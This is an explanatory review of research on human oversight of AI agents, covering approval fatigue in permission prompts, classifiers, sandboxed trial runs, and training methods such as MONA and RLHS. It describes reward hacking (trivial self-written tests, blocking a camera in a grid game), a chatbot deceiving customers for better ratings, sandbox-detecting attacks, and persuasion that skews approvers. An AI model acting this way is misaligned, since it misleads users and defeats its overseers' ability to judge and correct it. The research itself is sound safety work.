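*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. The researchers recruited 248 people online and gave each six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, exchanging currency and planning a trip. They chose the tasks so that the agent's first plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or change each action as the agent proposed it, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

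All participants also said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct result. This is a prediction about an action that hasn't happened yet, and the simulation then showed whether it was right. The results for the 63 people who could not change anything are the easiest to read:

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
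| Paying a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip | correct | 81% | 6% |

Success varied from 0% to 98%, but trust stayed between 79% and 94%. On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as often (86%) as the correct ones (87%).

Some of the failures were impossible to see in the plan. The trip plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually picked an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. The flaw in the currency plan was visible only to someone who knew how the system worked. The plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out.

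Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency task from 0% to 10–13%, but made all three correct plans worse on average. Among people who could edit plans but not check individual actions, the success rate for setting alarms fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, the results were correct 54% of the time without human involvement, 47% with editing alone, 53% with checks on each action, and 56% with both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

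Editing the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate either. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple of the plans clearly needed another look.

Checking each action helped most with the trip, where it raised success from 6% to 23%. People could see which itinerary the agent was about to choose. They could also repeat a step after seeing its result, so this part of the experiment combined approving actions in advance with judging them by their results.

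The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study came out. Even with a correct plan, it failed about a third of the time, often because it filled in a wrong detail or tried an action that didn't exist. Current agents would do much better on tasks this simple, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust may be less dated, since newer models write plans that look at least as plausible. But participants had little reason to read closely, because the money in the tasks was simulated and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was five pence.

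Professional developers have more at stake, but many of them skim plans too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line. This is reasonable if all the mistakes end up in the code, where the developer can find and reverse them, but it does not protect against a plan that deletes data while it is being carried out.

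### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous, decides whether they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

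A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts of the cases in which they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

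| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. People who repeatedly answer the same kind of question tend to stop reading it, which the industry calls approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity name it as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action.

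Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A person who stops 13.6% of the dangerous requests stops one or two and lets the other eight or nine run. If the same person also refuses 3% of the harmless requests, or about 300, fewer than one refusal in 200 prevents harm. A classifier that stops 89% of the dangerous requests lets about one run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real commands from the company's employees, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate it would block about 40 harmless requests and 9 dangerous ones, so nearly one block in five would stop a dangerous request.

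The experiment's testers may have been more careless than developers usually are, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier and sells the product, which customers can use more if it stops less often to ask for approval. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, so a high catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to block everything, although the earlier 0.4% figure makes this unlikely for the classifier.

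The classifier's 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems. An AI model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The safety systems may also flag sessions in the two modes for different reasons. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live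 systems themselves.

### How often people say no

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to run a command, according to Anthropic. Rejection rates don't measure accuracy, because a skilled approver and one who picks at random can reject equally often. The gap therefore doesn't show that people judge plans more carefully. The right rate also depends on how many commands are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is, a perfect approver would reject 0.1% of them, and nearly all the rejections at a 3% rate would be mistakes.

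People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different solution. Nobody carries out the rejected plan, so the records can't show whether it would have failed. This matters more if a company uses approvals to train its agents. The experiment with the paid testers avoids the problem because the researchers planted commands they knew were dangerous.

Late in their sessions, testers stopped only 5% of dangerous commands, close to the 3% figure for ordinary users. If testers rejected harmless requests about as often as ordinary users do, they could by then hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

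### Developers who check the code but not the command

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their own work with coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

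Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that the two checks require different things. Developers reviewing code examine something that already exists and can come back to it later, but when approving a command they have to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code.

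Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

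The survey relied on people's reports of their own habits, and approving a familiar command quickly isn't necessarily a mistake. The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers discarded most of the submissions as incomplete or suspect. The survey supports the experiment's finding that people often approve without looking closely, but it can't show how many dangerous commands they let through.

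Many users stop answering the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In earlier company figures described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced advance approval with watching the work and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

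### Not looking and not being able to tell

A tester may approve a dangerous command because they did not read it, or because they read it but did not foresee what it would do.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention. A command doesn't become harder to understand because 50 others came before it, so the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people had stopped reading. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so part of the fall could have occurred because people who clicked fast from the start were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

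The experiment can't show how many testers would have recognised the danger if they had looked carefully. To find out, researchers would have to show similar testers the same commands one at a time and ask what each command would do. The 13.6% therefore measures how approval works when people have other things to do, not how well they can foresee consequences.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent filled the file with the raw invoice data several steps earlier. Even an attentive approver could not notice the problem from the request alone.

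The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
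| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, so many mistakes with ordinary prompts probably come from what the prompts leave out. The benefit of spelling out the combined effect is less certain. The adjusted estimate was an improvement of about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. Even with the best screen, which showed all the relevant facts, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests.

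Only 20 people used each screen, so all these figures are rough. Half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which probably kept them alert. People with the plainest screen stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different requests and people, but part of the gap is probably because danger was rare in Anthropic's sessions.

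Better information also takes time to read. Reviewing 10,000 requests at 33 seconds each would take about 92 hours, and perhaps ten of them would be dangerous. Asking for approval less often would help. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, and records and later checks for low-risk ones. The timing of the requests matters too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that checks partway through a long task cut the time to finish it by 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them to confirming only at the end.

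### Running the command before deciding

An approver can have a command run where its effects are reversible, instead of predicting what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that does this. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network and runs the command while recording what happens. It then condenses the record into a short report of the files that changed, the protected files the command read, its output and any attempts to connect to the internet. An approver reads the report together with the user's request and the conversation so far. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

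The experiment in Caper compares three ways of judging the same commands: from the conversation, from a prediction of their effects, and from effects the system observed. The approver is an AI model, so the experiment doesn't test human judgement.

The researchers wrote 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would also damage a file that the user hadn't mentioned. They paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command ran. An approver who knew only the request and the command therefore couldn't tell the two tasks apart.

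| What the AI approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation alone | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

An AI model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to. The predictions prevented harm at least as well as observation did, and the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, which could be chance. But the approver also blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins when it saw predicted effects, compared with one when it saw observed effects. The twins show the advantage of the trial run, because an approver can always reduce harm by refusing more, but few people would keep using a system that refused most of their harmless commands.

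Missing information explains some of these false alarms. The approver blocked every twin whose harmless code was in a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. But it also blocked 46% of the twins whose code was in a single readable script. According to the researchers, a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so it tends to refuse.

Trial runs also show outcomes that are normally unknown when a command is refused. When Caper blocks a command, the command has already run in the sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the workspace, and its effects there are on record.

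The approver still has to recognise which effects matter. When a weaker AI model was the approver, seeing the observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, though that rise could be due to chance. The contents of the report matter too. When the researchers removed the passages showing how each file's text had changed, the main approver let 13.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm instead of 7.8%.

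It also matters who judges the effects and when. One system tested against Caper shows the agent what changed after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. With that system, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 of the tasks, and the damage remained in 33 of the other 36.

These tasks suited Caper well because its developers assembled them from an earlier collection, and comparing the workspace before and after reveals deleted or overwritten files. Caper's advantage was smaller but still clear on 682 tasks from another group, with more varied kinds of harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of these tasks with Caper, 19.7% without an approver, and 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, the best of the six existing systems in the comparison.

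Auto mode did much worse on the tasks with hidden harm, where 62.7% ended badly. A classifier that catches most clearly dangerous commands may therefore miss commands whose text looks harmless. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't exactly describe Anthropic's product. However, when they added Caper's trial runs and kept the same agent and approver model, the share that ended badly fell to 6.9%.

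### Effects that a trial run can't capture

Restoring a snapshot undoes only what happened inside the sandbox. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or delete a password that has reached someone else's computer. Caper therefore blocks the network during the trial and reports where the command tried to connect. The approver still has to predict what the outside service would have done in response.

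The report also describes only one run. A command may behave differently at another time of day, with other data or on a busier machine. A migration that works on a copy of the database can still fail later on the live one, while customers are placing orders. Wu, Chen and colleagues add that an attacker could write code that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there, delays the damage, or spreads it over several commands that each look harmless. None of their test tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways.

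Some consequences of a command appear only after a trial run has ended. A run lasting a few seconds can show that the command deleted old records, but not that the accountants will need them in March. Whether the deletion is acceptable depends on what the user wanted and on how other people use the data.

Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with reports like Caper's, but the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggests they might. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. The researchers suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, and they propose testing whether previews of a command's effects improve decisions or only make people more confident. Such a test would need long sessions in which dangerous commands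 are rare, because people may stop reading even clear reports under those conditions.

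## Training AI on the results people foresee or on the results they see

A user who refuses a command stops only that command, but a person's judgement during training can change how an agent behaves in every later task. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers can reward actions that a person expects to turn out well, which is a form of advance approval, or actions that did turn out well.

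Suppose an agent is learning to migrate databases of orders. An engineer could score each step the agent proposes by how much they expect it to help, but the scores will be wrong whenever the engineer's predictions are. Or the company could let the agent finish the migration on a test copy and reward it if the totals in the new database match the old ones. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's foresight, but the agent might learn to copy the old totals across without moving the orders. That would be reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through behaviour the designers did not want.

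### Rewarding what an overseer approves of

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

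Christiano accepted that this limits the agent, because an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, but he expected milder failures. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless, but it doesn't work against the overseer as a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might. He also saw that an agent might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because the overseer doesn't understand them.

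The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 to driving across when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating is about −9, so the agent doesn't cross.

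### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method for agents that work in many steps. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes an agent in state s<sub>i</sub> towards the action a<sub>i</sub> that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

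Here r is the reward for a step, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Because later rewards count, the agent can learn to do something now that makes them easier to earn. MONA instead maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent optimises only the current step, and the foresight comes from the overseer.

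Suppose an agent writes the checks for its own migration and then carries it out. A reviewer can tell whether each check is correct but not whether the checks cover enough. With invented rewards and γ = 1, the two methods compare like this:

| Checks the agent writes | Reviewer's score | Later reward for passing them | Ordinary objective | MONA's objective for writing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
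| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial checks, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong with them. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to score thorough checks more than 0.4 higher than trivial ones. MONA gives the agent no reason to switch to trivial checks, and it favours thorough ones if the reviewer scores them even slightly higher. If the scores are equal, the agent's choice depends on the habits it already had.

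Writing trivial checks and then passing them is an example of multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive for such hacking, using diagrams with arrows from each action to the things it affects. Training gives an agent an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary training, such paths run through all the later states and rewards, but under MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

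The proof covers only incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may still stumble on a multi-step hack whose first step happens to look good, or it may have learned such hacks in earlier training.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, researchers trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each an input with the output that correct code should give. An AI judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote the code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer because it would otherwise have solved the problems too well to improve much.

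Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the code later earned. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned any list unchanged. On the same problem, the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

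Across ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests the researchers had held back. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA seems to have worked by not reinforcing them.

The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it can't show how common such hacks are, because the researchers designed the task to allow one. They also built a series of auctions in which agents could collude. Agents with ordinary training tried colluding but ended up competing normally, as agents trained with MONA did, so the auctions couldn't show any benefit from MONA.

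### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a game on a 4 × 4 grid, in which the designers wanted an agent to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The game lasts at most 50 moves, so the agent loses at most half a point for moving and always scores more with two boxes than with one.

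The researchers based the approval on a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that behaves as intended. They calculated how well this policy would do from each position and used the result as the overseer's estimate. When the approval was accurate, an agent that optimised one move at a time pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised over enough moves blocked the camera.

To imitate an overseer with poor foresight, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The one-move agent then failed more often, and agents had to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizon gave good results without hacking. A developer would have to find that horizon without knowing how many moves a hack takes, so the researchers recommend a cautious guess. But when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly the value of a box, agents hacked more than they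 did with no approval at all.

In a separate experiment, reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes, even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. Trial runs can help an approver decide whether to allow a command, but using their results as a training reward could bring back some of the incentive that MONA removes.

A real overseer couldn't calculate perfect approval for every position, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from a trained model. It combined two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference as the reward. Heath compared the best result with figures from the original experiments:

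| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last row is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails the task has little opportunity to hack. Heath's agent trained for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

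### Good plans the overseer can't recognise

In a 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. The method loses good surprising plans as well as harmful ones.

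A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the result the overseer would get by taking over afterwards. At each step, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the overseer took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's expected result is at least as good as the overseer's own. But the proof assumes that overseers know how well they would do from positions they have never reached. The guarantee doesn't apply if their forecasts are as poor as many of the oncologists' forecasts of trials.

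Training can also still reward a MONA agent for persuading the overseer that a step is better than it is, because the overseer's approval is part of what the agent optimises. Hacks that take only one step remain possible too. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The MONA paper therefore recommends making each step small enough to evaluate, and combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps.

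Farquhar et al. did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to notice and correct hacks before they did serious harm. They see it as more useful when even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitoring to catch them all.

### Letting raters see what happened

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate responses right after reading them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this can reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. They propose "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation", which shows raters a simulated result before asking for their feedback.

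They distinguish two ways of estimating how useful a conversation was. Slightly simplified, these are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s)]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

where U(s) is how well things go for the person if the world is in state s. In the foresight value, b is what the person believes about the world, which depends on their state of mind z after the conversation. In the hindsight value, P is the belief of a separate model that simulates what happens next and doesn't see the conversation.

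Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. If a chatbot convinces the customer that a television is 90% likely to be suitable, the television's foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the television is unsuitable and the simulator has the product details, the television's hindsight value is −1. Flattering the customer changes only the foresight value.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and usually wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has the details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable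 one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

An AI model played the customers. For each choice between two chatbots, it gave its preference either right after the conversations or after learning whether the purchases were suitable. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-2-7B, on these preferences:

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
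| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After seeing a result simulated by a weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers' satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback was near the top of the scale, but they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't. The results were similar for advice on restaurants and online courses. The weaker simulator in the last row was the same small model as the chatbot, so even rough simulations helped.

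Customers who saw a result learned only about the product they had bought. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on such feedback told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model also had them. The customer found out that the $950 machine was suitable but not that the cheaper one had the same racks, so the feedback didn't penalise the false claim. This is the selective labels problem again, because the customer never saw the outcome of the other option. When customers got full information about all three products, their satisfaction and the value of their purchases rose together.

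Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly newer model with 200 people, each of whom used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

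People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the result, although one was giving them much worse advice. The 0.59 gap in value (plausible range about 0.4 to 0.8) is too large to be due to chance. Participants could only choose from a few fixed questions, and the researchers had generated the answers in advance. The study shows that the chatbot can mislead people in simple purchases, but it did not test how well people would do if they could question it freely.

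The AI customer seems to have been a reasonable substitute for people. In a separate check, its preference between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time would match all ten about 6% of the time.

Showing results helps only with consequences that appear in time. Liang and colleagues calculate how far a comparison can go wrong when the rater sees only the first N steps after the conversation. If the benefit per step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most

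$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. The rater may miss up to 3.1 of it after ten steps and up to 0.4 after 30. A chatbot could therefore earn high ratings for advice whose harms appear late.

### Bad information in both experiments

In response to *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues describe the problem it addresses as single-step reward hacking, because the chatbot misleads a person and earns a good rating in the same step. They would solve it by helping people judge single steps better. They would keep results out of the reward, because rewarding results creates the incentive for multi-step hacks. They think this approach will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

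The shop experiment doesn't show whether raters need to see results or only need better information, because the customers who gave immediate feedback couldn't check the product details. A rater with those details could have known before the purchase whether the television was suitable. To answer the question, researchers would have to train a third chatbot on immediate feedback from people who can check its claims.

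The programming experiment has the opposite weakness, because the result that ordinary training rewarded was the agent's score on tests it had written itself. If the researchers had rewarded the agent when its code passed the tests they held back, ordinary training would have been much less likely to encourage trivial tests. Each paper therefore shows that the kind of feedback it argues against fails when the AI controls the information behind that feedback. Which kind works better in practice probably depends on whether the AI can more easily mislead the approver or tamper with the measured result.

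Simulated results are harder to tamper with because the simulator doesn't receive the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the results, even if the simulator makes mistakes. But training can still reward the chatbot for steering people towards choices that the simulator wrongly predicts will go well. This can happen without anyone distorting a rating, because a search through many options tends to find those that the simulator overrates.

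### Why the best-rated plan disappoints

If people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option is disappointed by an average of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better. When the true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, according to a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original paper had reported 0.22.

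Plans usually differ in value, so suppose that each plan has a true value v and that an approver rates it at R = v + e, where e is the approver's error. Let the values and errors be independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings then have variance 2, and half of that variance comes from real differences between plans. The average true value of plans with a given rating is therefore

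$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid R]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\,R=\frac{R}{2}$$

The highest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 100 is 2.51. Multiplying these by √2, the standard deviation of the ratings, gives the average rating of the best-rated plan:

| Number of plans | Rating of the best-rated plan | Its true value | Disappointment | Value of the truly best plan |
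|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Considering more plans increases the disappointment but also leads to a better plan. An approver who considers only ten plans in order to avoid disappointment gives up 0.68 units of real value.

Halving every rating removes the disappointment. The best-rated of ten plans then gets an average rating of 1.09, which matches its average true value. But the order of the ratings doesn't change, so the approver picks the same plan as before. Halving calibrates the ratings without improving the approver's ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

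Calibration still matters when the approver has to decide whether to act. Suppose carrying out a plan uses resources worth 1.5 units. The best-rated of ten plans looks worthwhile with a rating of 2.18, but carrying it out loses 0.41 units on average. Halving the rating to 1.09 would lead the approver to refuse the plan. To find a better plan among the same ten, the approver needs to make smaller errors. If the standard deviation of the errors fell by half, the best-rated plan would be worth 1.38 units on average instead of 1.09.

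Adjusting the ratings can change which plan is chosen when some ratings are more reliable than others. Suppose a hurried reviewer, whose errors have a variance of 3, rates one plan at 2.0, and a careful reviewer, whose errors have a variance of 0.4, rates another at 1.4. The formula adjusts these ratings to 2.0/4 = 0.5 and 1.4/1.4 = 1.0, so the second plan is the better choice despite its lower original rating.

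### When the AI can influence the errors

The errors discussed so far were unrelated to the quality of the plans. The random errors in the camera experiment were too, so that experiment is a mild test of poor foresight. But an AI that writes its own proposals can affect how wrong the ratings are.

If an AI's persuasive style raises every plan's rating by the same amount, the plans stay in the same order, and the approver can subtract that amount. Persuasion does more damage when it raises the ratings of bad plans most. The shop chatbot, for example, gained little by praising suitable televisions, since the truth would have sold them, but it gained a lot by lying about unsuitable ones.

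To see how much this matters, suppose that for every unit by which a plan is worse, persuasion adds k units to its rating. With the same random errors u as before, the rating becomes

$$R=v-kv+u=(1-k)\,v+u$$

and the best-rated plan has these average true values:

| k | Best-rated of 10 plans | Best-rated of 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.30 | −0.49 |

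When k reaches 1, persuasion hides all the differences between good and bad plans, so picking the best-rated plan is no better than picking one at random. Above 1, it is worse than picking at random, and considering more plans increases the harm. Halving the ratings doesn't help then, because it leaves the plans in the same wrong order.

An approver could try to estimate k by comparing past ratings with results. But the estimate holds only while the AI's behaviour stays the same, and further training on approval may raise k. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it removes the AI's incentive to influence later rewards but leaves its incentive to influence the approval for the current step.

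Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain each action before the overseer rates it makes single-step hacks more likely. An explanation can reduce the overseer's random errors, but it can also give the agent a chance to persuade the overseer. If explanations halve the standard deviation of the random errors in the model above but raise k from 0 to 0.5, the two effects cancel, and the best-rated of ten plans is worth 1.09 with or without explanations. Developers could measure both effects by showing the explanations to only some raters and then carrying out a random sample of the plans.
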